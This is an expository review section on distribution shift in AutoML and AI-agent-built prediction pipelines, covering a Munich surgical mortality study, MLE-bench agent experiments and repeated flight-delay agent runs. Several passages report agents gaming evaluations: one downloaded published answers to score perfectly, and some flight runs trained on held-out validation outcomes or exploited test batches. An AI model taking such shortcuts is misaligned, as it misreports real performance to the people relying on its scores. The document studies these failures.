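Outside experiments and competitions, where researchers choose the data, nobody controls when the data change. The most detailed study of AutoML under such uncontrolled change comes from a university hospital in Munich, where the first wave of COVID-19 abruptly changed which patients had surgery. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that H2O AutoML had built from older records could still predict which patients would die in hospital after an operation.

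### The Munich study

The researchers collected records of non-cardiac operations and divided them by date.

| Period | Use | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to December 2019 | Development | 102,666 | 834 (0.8%) |
| January to March 2020 | Test before the pandemic | 4,802 | 49 (1.0%) |
| April and May 2020 | Test during the first wave | 2,251 | 22 (1.0%) |

The models could use only information the hospital had before the operation, such as age, existing illnesses, medication, laboratory values and codes for the planned surgery. About 12,000 raw fields became 2,775 input columns. Many columns had missing values, so the researchers added columns recording whether a value was present. A doctor's decision not to order a test can be informative about the patient. H2O replaced missing values with the mean or the most common value.

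H2O trained its models on 80% of the development data and validated them on the other 20%, with about the same share of deaths in each part. It built 649 models in 125 hours of computing. Of these, 269 used the data unmodified, and the others each used one of three modifications meant to make the models more robust.

### Two measures of performance

The first measure, AUROC (often shortened to AUC), is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

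The second is the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose doctors flag every patient whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold. Recall is the share of deaths they flag in advance, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. If $\pi$ is the death rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of survivors flagged by mistake, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

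Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing scores about $\pi$, which is 0.01 here.

When deaths are rare, the area under the precision-recall curve can fall much further than AUROC. Suppose 1% of patients die and the model flags half of them. If it also flags 5% of survivors, precision is 9.2%. If it flags 10% of survivors, precision drops to 4.8%. Survivors outnumber deaths by 99 to 1, so flagging another 5% of them adds many false positives.

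### Results

Every type of model did worse in the first wave. The table gives the average scores of the 269 unmodified models.

| Type of model | Models | AUROC, Jan–Mar | AUROC, Apr–May | Precision-recall area, Jan–Mar | Precision-recall area, Apr–May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized regression | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient boosting | 32 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
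| XGBoost | 198 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Neural network | 22 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Stacked ensemble | 14 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All | 269 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An AUROC of 0.92 means that, on average, 8% of survivors rank above a patient who died, compared with 13% at 0.87. In a group of 2,229 survivors, the number in the first-wave test, about 180 people would rank above that patient at 0.92 and about 290 at 0.87.

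The models' area under the precision-recall curve fell by almost 70% from its January to March value of 0.22, but by only about 40% from its validation average of 0.12. The January to March value was unusually good compared with validation, and the slightly higher death rate in those months can explain only a small part of the difference. AUROC fell from 0.90 in validation to 0.87.

### The three modifications

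None of the modifications prevented the loss.

- **Weighting by date.** The researchers gave the first of the 2,040 days in the development data a weight of 1/2040, the last day a weight of 1, and the days between them proportionate weights.
- **Recent data only.** They trained on cases from June to December 2019, which left 11,161.
- **Rescaling.** They converted numeric inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

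A few modified models lost less in the first wave or even improved, but most of those had done poorly before it.

These were weak remedies for a sudden event. The first two can help with gradual drift, but the development file ended in December 2019, so it held no information about April 2020 however its rows were weighted. Using only recent data also left about 90 deaths to learn from, if the death rate was the usual 0.8%. Rescaling hardly affects models built from decision trees, because it doesn't change the order of the values, and 232 of the 269 unmodified models used trees.

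The weighting may not have worked as intended either. Kagerbauer and colleagues write that they weighted the "input features" and then trained on them. If they multiplied the input values by the weights, a 60-year-old who had surgery halfway through the period would have been recorded as a 30-year-old. That would distort earlier cases without making them count for less. The usual method multiplies each case's contribution to the loss by its weight.

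The researchers also tried rescaling each test period with its own mean and standard deviation instead of one pair for all the data. They thought this might adjust better to covariate shift, but performance still fell in the first wave. They point out that nobody could have used this version in advance, because it needs data from the pandemic. They did not test importance weighting, which also needs inputs from the new period.

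### How much could be chance

The second test included only 22 deaths, so a few patients can change the scores considerably. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly an average over the patients who died. If a model ranks one of them as the patient at highest risk, that patient adds 1/22, or about 0.045, to the score. The models' average score in the first wave was 0.07, so one such patient more or less would have changed it by more than half.

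The published significance tests don't show whether the models would also do worse on 22 other deaths from the same weeks. Kagerbauer and colleagues used paired t-tests that counted each model as one observation, although all the models scored the same patients. Most types of model had p-values below 0.001. These tests indicate that another model of the same type would probably also do worse on the same 22 deaths. The p-values also depend on how many models of each type were built. AUROC fell by about 5% for both random forests and XGBoost, but the p-value for random forests was 0.14 because H2O had built only two of them.

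An earlier paper by the same group gives a better idea of the uncertainty. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained an XGBoost model on records up to March 2020 and tested it on April and May, again with 2,251 cases and 22 deaths. Its AUROC was 0.951 on earlier cases held back from training and 0.914 in the first wave. The first-wave figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.871 to 0.957, which includes the earlier figure. The intervals for the precision-recall area are much narrower, but they seem to have been calculated as if all 2,251 cases were equally informative about a score that depends mainly on the 22 deaths.

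False alarms provide firmer evidence, because there were 2,229 survivors. At a fixed threshold, the share of survivors flagged by this model rose from 7.3% to 10.6%, which is more than chance would explain. The model still flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died, or 77%, compared with 72% before. So the inputs had changed in a way that raised the predicted risks. This doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, since a correct model would also flag more people if the patients were sicker.

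After the first wave, the model's AUROC rose again, to 0.931 that summer and 0.944 the following winter. Either a temporary change in the patients or chance variation in a sample with 22 deaths could explain this recovery.

### Covariate shift or concept shift

Kagerbauer and colleagues attribute the loss to both covariate shift and concept drift. They support covariate shift with statistical tests that found significant changes in many inputs between the development data and the first wave. However, several of those inputs had already changed in the January to March data, on which the models still did well.

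| | 2014–2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 56 | 56 | 58 |
| Severe illness (class 3 on the anesthetists' five-point scale), among patients with a score | 19.6% | 25.2% | 26.2% |
| No score on that scale | 29.8% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Red blood cells ordered before surgery | 27.0% | 30.9% | 37.7% |
| No result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation | 46.4% | 39.1% | 39.0% |

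Most of the rise in severe illness came before the pandemic, as did the fall in missing values. (The study reports no significant change in the illness score before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts.) Orders for blood rose further in the first wave and could have mattered more. But the researchers did not test whether any particular change lowered the scores, and a large change in an input does not prove that it was the cause.

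Their evidence for concept shift is that the best models in the first wave relied on different inputs from the best models before it. For example, the best neural network before the pandemic relied mainly on surgical codes, while the best one in the first wave relied on laboratory values and the number of consultations. But the first-wave candidates were ranked on only 22 deaths, so luck partly determined which one won, and its inputs could easily differ from the earlier winner's without any concept shift.

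The stable death rate is only limited evidence against label shift, because 22 deaths in 2,251 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Even if the true rate did change, label shift alone could not explain a real fall in AUROC, because AUROC depends on how patients who die rank against those who survive, not on how many die.

A stable death rate does not rule out concept shift either. If the patients were sicker, the overall rate should have risen unless patients with the same recorded details died less often than before, which would be concept shift. Separating concept shift from the change in patients would require splitting the performance drop by type of shift, which the study does not do.

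### Comparison with models set up by researchers

Kagerbauer and colleagues did not build a model by hand for comparison, so their study cannot show whether automation made the loss worse. The earlier paper allows an indirect comparison because Andonov and colleagues set up an XGBoost model and a neural network themselves, although they too used software to tune the settings.

| Model | AUROC, Apr–May 2020 | Precision-recall area, Apr–May 2020 |
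|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, set up by researchers | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| Neural network, set up by researchers | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost from H2O AutoML, average of 198 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Stacked ensemble from H2O AutoML, average of 14 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With 22 deaths, these differences are too small to favor either approach. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers' models were trained on three more months of data and the H2O figures are averages over good and bad models. The falls in score are even less comparable, because the researchers measured theirs from a score on randomly held-back cases from 2014 to March 2020, while H2O's were measured from a score on the first three months of 2020.

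Andonov and colleagues also retrained their models with the first-wave cases added. That summer, the retrained XGBoost had a precision-recall area of 0.052, compared with 0.150 for the old version on the same patients. The retrained neural network's AUROC was 0.747, compared with 0.907 for the old one. They conclude that hospitals should not retrain too early after a change that may be temporary. But first-wave cases made up only 2% of the new training data, and the researchers had also retuned the settings, so something other than those cases may have caused the drop. By the second wave, the two versions of XGBoost were almost equal again (0.174 and 0.177).

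No doctor used any of these models to treat patients. The two papers measure how predictions deteriorate on stored records, and neither sets a score below which a model counts as failed. Kagerbauer and colleagues describe one possible failure, in which a model with low precision sends too many patients to high-dependency beds when the hospital is short of them.

### How often anyone tests AutoML models on outside data

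External validation means testing a finished model on data independent of its development data. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models written for cancer doctors, distinguishes temporal validation, on later patients at the same center, from the stricter geographical validation, on patients at other centers. The Munich tests were temporal. Without either kind, a hospital has only the model's score on a split of its development data, which cannot reveal shift.

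Such tests are rare in research on diabetes, a common subject for medical prediction models. In *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, Castonguay, Hegg-Deloye and colleagues (2026) searched six databases for studies from 2015 to 2025 that used AutoML to predict the risk of type 2 diabetes. They found 851 records, screened 743, read 59 in full and included 13.

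Only a few of the 13 had tested a model on outside data or on patients followed forward in time. The review gives no exact number but cites two examples, one of which concerns how people use a digital prevention program rather than diabetes prediction.

Models sometimes did worse in these tests than in internal ones. Shift is one possible reason. Another is that the internal score was too high because the researchers had chosen the model that happened to do best on the internal test. AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across the 13 studies, and the very high values were more common in studies with a high risk of bias. Values near 0.99 came mostly from splits of the original data or from tasks other than predicting new cases of diabetes.

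The review also covers less AutoML than its title suggests, because Castonguay and colleagues counted any pipeline that automated at least one key step. They classified two of the 13 studies as fully automated, one as semi-automated and ten as mainly manual. None of the studies published its full code, so other hospitals could not easily run the missing tests.

External validation is often neglected outside AutoML too. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found it in 21 of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, and *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* found it in 19 of 152 studies of medical machine learning, about one in eight in each case.

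### What practitioners report

People who use AutoML at work might know of failures that are never published in a medical journal. *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 of them, held between May and July 2022 and lasting 45 minutes on average. Nine worked in technology and the others in fields such as healthcare, finance and research. Four researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

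The main problems the users reported were that they could not adapt the tools enough to their own tasks, could not see how the tools reached their results, and worried about the privacy of their data. They did not report distribution shift as a problem.

Two cases come close to showing a failure caused by distribution shift. A researcher testing a voice-operated app found that a commercial service often transcribed "7 to 9" as "729", so she asked her participants to say "7 to 9 AM" instead. The head of technology at a health organization in Kenya was replacing a commercial service with an in-house one, partly because translating from Swahili reduced accuracy. In both cases, the service may have been trained on data unlike the users' own. But neither user had measured a drop in performance from one dataset to another, and the service may never have been good at the task.

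Some of the users' habits would leave them exposed to shift. One user had AutoML retrain on new inputs and could deploy the new model automatically if its score passed a threshold. If that score came from held-back rows of the same new data, a model trained on a corrupted column could still pass, as has happened at Meta. Another user compared AutoML's credit scores with those of her company's previous model and treated a large difference as a warning. This comparison can catch a faulty new model, but if the customers have changed, both models may be wrong in the same way.

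The interviews are weak evidence that shift is harmless. Sun and colleagues asked about limitations in general, and they recruited more than half of the participants by word of mouth. Users may also not report silent failures because they don't notice them.

In *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations of Industry-Leading AutoML*, Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) examined 54 academic publications and 108 other sources, such as blog posts and business reports, all from 2017 to 2022. Each source had to mention an AutoML tool from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM. They extracted 18 benefits and 25 limitations from these sources, and noted whether each source gave evidence or only made a claim.

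Distribution shift is not one of the 25 limitations. The closest is that AutoML tools offer too little support for monitoring and updating models, which two academic papers report. Lack of transparency appears in 16 sources and poor performance in ten. The examples of poor performance involve hard tasks, such as telling viral from bacterial pneumonia in images, and Quaranta and colleagues do not trace any of them to a difference between development and deployment data.

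Shift therefore appears in the review as something to guard against. Quaranta and colleagues mention drift as a reason to monitor models in use, and suggest that AutoML could retrain them automatically. Users' ability to notice the problem depends on the product. Google's and Microsoft's AutoML services include monitoring, and Amazon sells it as a separate service. Open-source tools such as Auto-sklearn and TPOT generally offer less.

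The review has more direct evidence of execution failures. In one interview study it covers, users of open-source AutoML said that heavy workloads often crashed their systems and that lack of memory was one of their main technical problems. As in the NeurIPS competition, these crashes can happen without any change in the distribution.

### Failures in live use

None of these works documents an AutoML pipeline that failed in live use because of distribution shift. A convincing case would need to show that a pipeline built by AutoML met its performance target in development, that its measured results in live use fell short, and that a change in the data caused the shortfall. The Munich study measured outcomes but not in live use, and the interviews cover live use but include no measurements from before and after a change.

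Such failures may still be common. Companies have little reason to publish the failures they discover, and they may not discover a failure at all if they never collect the true outcomes. A company that does publish a failure may blame the data or the model without mentioning that AutoML chose the pipeline.

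## Do AI agents that write pipelines fail in the same way?

An AutoML system searches among steps and settings that its designers listed. A large language model (LLM), which has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text and code, can write a pipeline from scratch. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop, with tools for reading files and executing code. Like an AutoML system, the agent usually keeps the pipeline with the best validation score, so a shift can lead it to the wrong choice in the same way. But an agent often also writes the code that computes the score, and a mistake in that code can make a poor pipeline look good.

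### How an agent builds a pipeline

Suppose the lender gives an agent its file of past loans, a description of the task and a time limit. The agent then works roughly as follows:

1. It inspects the file and writes a script that cleans the data, trains a model and measures its error on held-back loans.
2. It runs the script. If the script crashes, the agent reads the error message and corrects the code.
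3. It reads the validation score.
4. It revises the script, for example by adding a column or trying another type of model, and returns to step 2.
5. When the time runs out, it submits the version with the best score.

The software around the model, called a harness, controls what information the model receives and which tools it can use. Some harnesses store many candidate scripts and select which one to revise next, while others let the model work in a single long session.

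*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 1 October 2026) tested these designs one at a time. The largest improvement came from letting the model run code itself instead of only replying with a finished script. With GLM 5.2, an openly available model, none of the further additions tested, such as teams of cooperating agents, brought a significant gain.

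### MLE-bench

Researchers often test these agents on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The tasks include predicting taxi fares in New York, recognizing diseased plants and classifying brain activity. The agent receives training data with outcomes and submits predictions for test data without them. The benchmark then compares the agent's score with those of the people who entered the original competition. The medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal. The percentile is the share of human entries that the agent beats.

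The test data stand in for deployment data, but they don't necessarily differ in distribution from the development data. Kaggle keeps its own test outcomes secret. For at least two tasks, on kidney images and on gestures, the preparation scripts that Brilliantov and colleagues corrected take the test cases from Kaggle's labelled training data. If a script draws its test rows at random from the same file as the training rows, the two sets differ only by chance, and a drop in score between validation and test has a cause other than shift.

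An agent on MLE-bench can also inspect all the test inputs before it submits anything. A lender can't inspect next year's applications.

### Why a good score may not hold

For a finished pipeline $f$, the difference between its loss in deployment and its validation loss has two parts:

$$R_Q(f) - \hat R(f) = \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{R_P(f) - \hat R(f)}_{\text{error in the validation score}}.$$

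The validation score can be wrong even if $P = Q$, either because the agent has reused the same validation rows too often or because the pipeline uses leaked information that it will not have in deployment.

| Reason | In the loan case | Would fresh loans from the old period expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse | The agent scores many scripts on the same held-back loans and keeps one that suits them by luck | Yes |
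| Leakage | The script uses outcomes or other details that nobody knows when a customer applies | Yes, if the fresh loans come without those details |
| Shift | Next year's applicants differ from past ones | No |

Reusing held-back data to compare scripts can inflate the best score even when every script is sound. Suppose an agent writes 50 scripts that are each right for 80% of loans, and scores them on the same 500 held-back loans. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the scripts make unrelated errors, the best score will be about 84%, compared with about 81% if 5,000 loans were held back. Real scripts tend to make similar errors on the same loans, which reduces the effect.

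Leakage from the test data is harder to notice on a benchmark because it raises the test score too. A pipeline that has copied the test outcomes may show no gap between validation and test scores, yet fail on new data.

### The gap between validation and test

Toledo and colleagues (2025) measured what agents lose by choosing their final entry with a validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by test score instead would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real competitor could choose this way, because the test outcomes are secret. The figure slightly overstates the loss, since the entry with the highest test score ranks first partly through luck on the test rows. It measures the loss from choosing imperfectly among an agent's own candidates, whatever the cause.

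Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to reduce this loss by taking evaluation away from the agent. Before the search began, they divided the labelled data once at random. The agent trained on 80%, a separate program used 10% to score candidates during the search, and the last 10% was used to choose which candidate to submit. The agent never saw the labels in either 10% portion. In the comparison version, the agent made its own validation splits and reported its own scores.

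Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 MLE-bench tasks. The table gives their average percentiles.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed splits, scored by a separate program | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| The agent's own splits and scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The averages imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 percentile points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Without the separate evaluation, two more days of searching brought no improvement.

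Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame this stagnation on noise in the evaluation, whereas earlier researchers had blamed overfitting of the agent's pipelines to the validation rows. Hambardzumyan's team found that, under their method, choosing the final entry with the rows used throughout the search worked almost as well as choosing it with untouched rows. If the agent had overfitted the reused rows, the untouched rows should have led to a clearly better choice. When an agent instead changes its validation split from one script to the next, a weak script can win because it got an easy split. The team also saw bugs in agents' evaluation code that produced perfect scores regardless of the data, so a correctly evaluated script could no longer win.

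The experiment combined fixed splits, secret outcomes and separate scoring code, so it can't show which helped most. Even with all three, the chosen entry was still about 4 percentile points behind the agent's best. Random splits like these also can't reveal a later shift.

Brilliantov and colleagues measured the same kind of gap with GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench tasks, giving each method 24 hours. When the agent started from scratch several times and submitted the attempt that looked best, its submission fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best one available. When it worked in one continuous session, the shortfall was 1.9 points. They think the single session did better because it kept using the same validation code, which would fit the noise explanation.

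Running agents in parallel can widen the gap between the best entries and those chosen by validation score. On 14 harder tasks, the best entries from three agents that could message one another had an average percentile of 68.6, but the entries chosen by validation score averaged only 58.9. A single session's best entries averaged 69.3 and its chosen entries 66.5. The parallel agents found pipelines nearly as good as the single session's but were much worse at selecting them.

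Brilliantov and colleagues caution that some of their confidence intervals are too wide to support strong claims about effect sizes. They consider their evidence stronger for the claim that a simple harness does no worse than an elaborate one. The figures of 6.8 and 1.9 points therefore suggest that the evaluation method matters, but they are only rough estimates of how much.

### How much agents overfit

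Agents don't necessarily overfit when they use the same validation data many times. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with Claude Opus on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. One agent used validation scores to search for a good model. A second agent then received the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). It had no access to the validation data or the first agent's code.

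The second agent largely matched the first one's performance. A description that short has room for a type of model and a few settings, but not for the quirks of thousands of validation rows. So most of the first agent's success must have come from choices that also work on other data from the same source.

In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. It did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better. Such limited feedback also makes it possible to calculate how misleading a validation score can be. After at most $T$ submissions, the agent knows nothing about the validation data except which submissions were improvements. The first always counts as one, so the model at the $j$-th improvement is one of at most

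$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possibilities. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ validation rows, its validation loss then differs from its true loss by at most

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

except with a probability of $\delta_j$. With 5,000 validation rows, 50 submissions, up to seven improvements and 95% confidence overall, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

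Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximize the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These gains disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce them from a short description.

These results can be consistent with the loss of 9 to 13 points in medal rate because the two measure different things. When several entries have close scores, a small error can put the wrong one first, and a medal can depend on a small difference. In the normal runs, Bertran and colleagues also computed every score outside the agent's reach, an arrangement that closed most of the gap for Hambardzumyan and colleagues.

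The limit $\varepsilon_j$ does not cover distribution shift, because its proof assumes that the validation rows are drawn independently from $P$, and the true loss, $R_P(f)$, is also defined on $P$.

### Software that fits only the visible cases

A coding agent can also satisfy every example it sees but neglect the job's other requirements. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested coding agents on building other agents, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent started with an empty folder, a written description of what the customer wanted and two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six more cases, some of which tested requirements the examples did not cover.

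They compared five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex harness. Products built from scratch that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the further cases. Some worked only for the examples, and others contained code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran. The scores changed but stayed low when the builders got more examples or were told to test their work.

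This resembles a pipeline that does well on validation data and badly in deployment, but it is weak evidence about distribution shift. The products are agents rather than predictive models. The researchers also deliberately chose further cases unlike the examples. The written description covered what those cases tested, so a builder that followed it could have passed them, whereas a lender has no description of how next year's borrowers will behave.

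### Leaked answers

MLE-bench itself has had leaks. Brilliantov and colleagues corrected four of the 30 tasks they used. In the kidney task, the test folder contained the outlines that the agent was supposed to draw. In the gesture task, the test recordings still had their labels. In a task on locating smartphones, the folder included the log that the true positions came from. The benchmark's maintainers had documented these faults but left them in place so that older results would remain comparable.

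The fault in the fourth task resembles feature shift. Kaggle's competitors had the three-dimensional structure of every molecule whose magnetic property they had to predict, but the benchmark supplied structures only for the training molecules. A model that relied on them could do well in validation and then lack its most useful inputs on the test set. An agent could discover this by looking in the test folder, whereas a lender might learn only after launch that a column has disappeared.

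Agents also find answers outside the files they receive. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. After reading its code, they considered only six of those 11 results clean. For a task on financial reports, the agent had downloaded the correct answers from a public website and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a previous best of 0.78. The table would be useless for a new question, so the pipeline would have to use an ordinary language model instead.

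A model may also remember a published solution from its training text. GPT-4o won no medals in the MLE-bench competitions launched after 2022, which *SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) presents as a strong sign of such recall. Another possible explanation is that the newer competitions are harder.

### Generated code that crashes or borrows from the test data

Ovcharenko and colleagues report that, in their own experience with AIDE, an agent that searches over versions of a script, often up to a quarter of its pipelines did not run at first. In several cases the agent tried to use a library that was not installed, and all its code failed until someone changed the instructions or installed the library. These failures happen during development, when an agent can still read the error and try again, and they don't involve any change in the data.

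Ovcharenko and colleagues also found that several generated pipelines joined the training and test data before cleaning them, for instance by filling in missing values or rescaling a column. This is common in public Kaggle code, because competitors have the whole test set and care only about their score on it. They suspect that language models learned this from such code. They found examples in published code from AIDE and another system, CatDB, but did not count how often this occurs.

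A pipeline can't rely on this habit in deployment, where the later rows don't exist yet when the model has to make a decision. Suppose a script rescales income with the mean and standard deviation of all the loans it receives:

- If applications arrive singly, the mean equals the applicant's own income and the standard deviation is zero. The scaled value is zero divided by zero, which is invalid.
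- If the lender processes a day's applications together, the result depends on who else applied. With a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, an income of 50,000 becomes +1 on a day when applicants average 40,000 and −1 on a day when they average 60,000.
- If the pipeline stores the old values and reuses them, it runs normally. But its test score came from a version that had partly adjusted to the test data, so the score may be too high.

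The last problem is worst under covariate shift, because rescaling a benchmark's training and test data together can hide part of a change in the inputs. The lender doesn't get that benefit when its inputs change in deployment.

### Repeated runs on flight delays

Most of these studies use random splits or test data without a known date. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used data from different years. They gave agents a working script that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it.

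| Flights from | Rows | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 100,000 | Training |
| 2006 | 100,000 | Validation, with outcomes the agent could use for scoring but not for training |
| 2006 | 1,000,000 | Test, which no agent saw |
| 2007 | 1,000,000 | A later check, added after the runs |

They combined three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each combination 52 times under the same conditions. Each run could try up to 40 versions of the script. The typical standard deviation of test AUC across identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. A single run is therefore weak evidence of which agent or model is better.

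Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, and they included the seven highest scores.

| Runs | Number | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the validation outcomes | 5 | 0.7855 to 0.8293 |
| Computed inputs from the batch of flights they were scoring | 5 | 0.7116 to 0.8036 |
| Followed the rules | 302 | Up to 0.7695 |

Anyone who picked the best run by score alone would have chosen a rule-breaker.

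The runs that used the batch did something much like joining training and test data. The way the researchers built the dataset may explain why this could help. They drew equal numbers of late and punctual flights, although late flights are much rarer in reality. If one flight in five is late, a late flight is four times as likely to be drawn as a punctual one. A day with 60 late flights out of 100 then supplies 75% more rows than a day with 20 out of 100, so the number of flights in the batch from the same day is a clue to how many were late. The count would be much less informative in an airline's complete schedule.

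The dataset also has a leak that affects every run. The departure time is when the flight actually left, although the instructions called it the scheduled time. The comparison between agents is still fair, but none of these pipelines could forecast a delay before departure.

### How much comes from the difference between years

The runs that trained on the validation outcomes had labelled flights from 2006, the year of the test, while the others had labelled flights only from 2005. The higher scores of the runs with 2006 data could mean that a one-year gap between training and test data substantially hurts performance, but those runs also had twice as much labelled data. And because the columns include the month and the day, their models could learn that delays were common on a particular day in 2006 and apply this to test flights from the same day.

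Learning about particular days can't be the whole explanation, because these runs also scored well above the others on flights from 2007. Either more data or more recent data could have helped on those flights. To separate the two, researchers would need to give the agents another 100,000 flights from 2005 and see how far the scores rose. Without that test, the advantage of these runs can't be used to measure the effect of shift.

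The check on 2007 flights is better evidence. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the programs in the same way and scored them on both years. They included 156 further runs with a larger model, GLM-5.3, but left out four of these that had already failed to execute on the 2006 test.

| | 2006 test | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the starting script | 0.7148 | 0.7175 |
| Average gain over it, 446 runs that followed the rules | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
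| Runs that did worse than the starting script | 0 | 33 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three runs instead of one | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

Only a third of the agents' improvement carried over to flights from 2007. Overfitting to the validation rows can't explain the loss, because the improvement had already held on a million unseen flights from 2006. Within each combination of agent and model, the runs ranked almost the same on the validation rows as on the 2006 test, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between the 2006 test and the 2007 flights was only 0.38.

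The programs were therefore better suited to 2006 than to 2007, which is an effect of distribution shift as defined here. The starting script did slightly better in 2007, so that year was not simply harder to predict. The shift also led to selection error, since the run that was best in 2006 was often not the best in 2007. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not investigate what caused the shift. Airlines may have changed their schedules, or the weather may have caused delays at different airports. Results from one pair of years can't show whether agents would lose as much in other years.

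The flight study can't show whether agents are more vulnerable to shift than AutoML either, because no AutoML system was tested on the same task. None of the agent studies discussed here deliberately changed the data distribution to test whether a finished predictive pipeline would fail. Researchers could adapt the drift tests of Celik and Vanschoren, or the missing-column tests of Cheng and colleagues, by giving agents and AutoML systems the same development data.

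## How does this compare with distribution shift in deployed models generally?

Models that people build by hand also lose accuracy when the data change, and researchers have studied those losses for much longer than they have studied AutoML. Most of the causes are unrelated to who built the model. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) lists biased sampling, changing environments, new ways of measuring or describing the same thing, and kinds of cases that were absent from training. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand from past use and weather may fail as renewable energy spreads, and a classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a fox correctly.

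### Benchmarks of natural shift

In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues collected ten datasets in which the shift occurred naturally rather than through a researcher's editing. For one dataset, a model trained on slides from three hospitals has to classify images of lymph node tissue as tumor or normal. With standard training, it correctly classified about 93% of new images from those hospitals, but only about 70% of images from a hospital that was not in the training data.

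Most of the WILDS datasets contain images or text, whereas AutoML systems mostly work on tables. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) provides 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data from fields such as finance and health. Training methods designed for robustness reduced the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted data, but they also lowered accuracy on the familiar data. The size of the gap was strongly related to changes in how common each outcome was.

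Part of that relation is arithmetic. The pipeline that predicts repayment for everyone drops from 90% to 80% accuracy when the default rate rises from 10% to 20%. Both benchmarks keep the columns the same, so unlike TabFSBench, they don't test missing inputs.

### Changing users of language models

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) apply the same idea to the prompts people type into language models. They took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by date, by type of user and by location, which gave 192 pairs of training and test data. The types of user differ in when people started and how many prompts they send per day.

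They then trained three small open models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each learned to imitate answers from OpenAI's models. For every pair, they compared the model with one trained from the same starting point on data that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which model's answer was better on 100 prompts per pair.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Pairs | Similarity of prompts | Lost to the matched model | Beat the matched model |
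|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same prompts score 0.96. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

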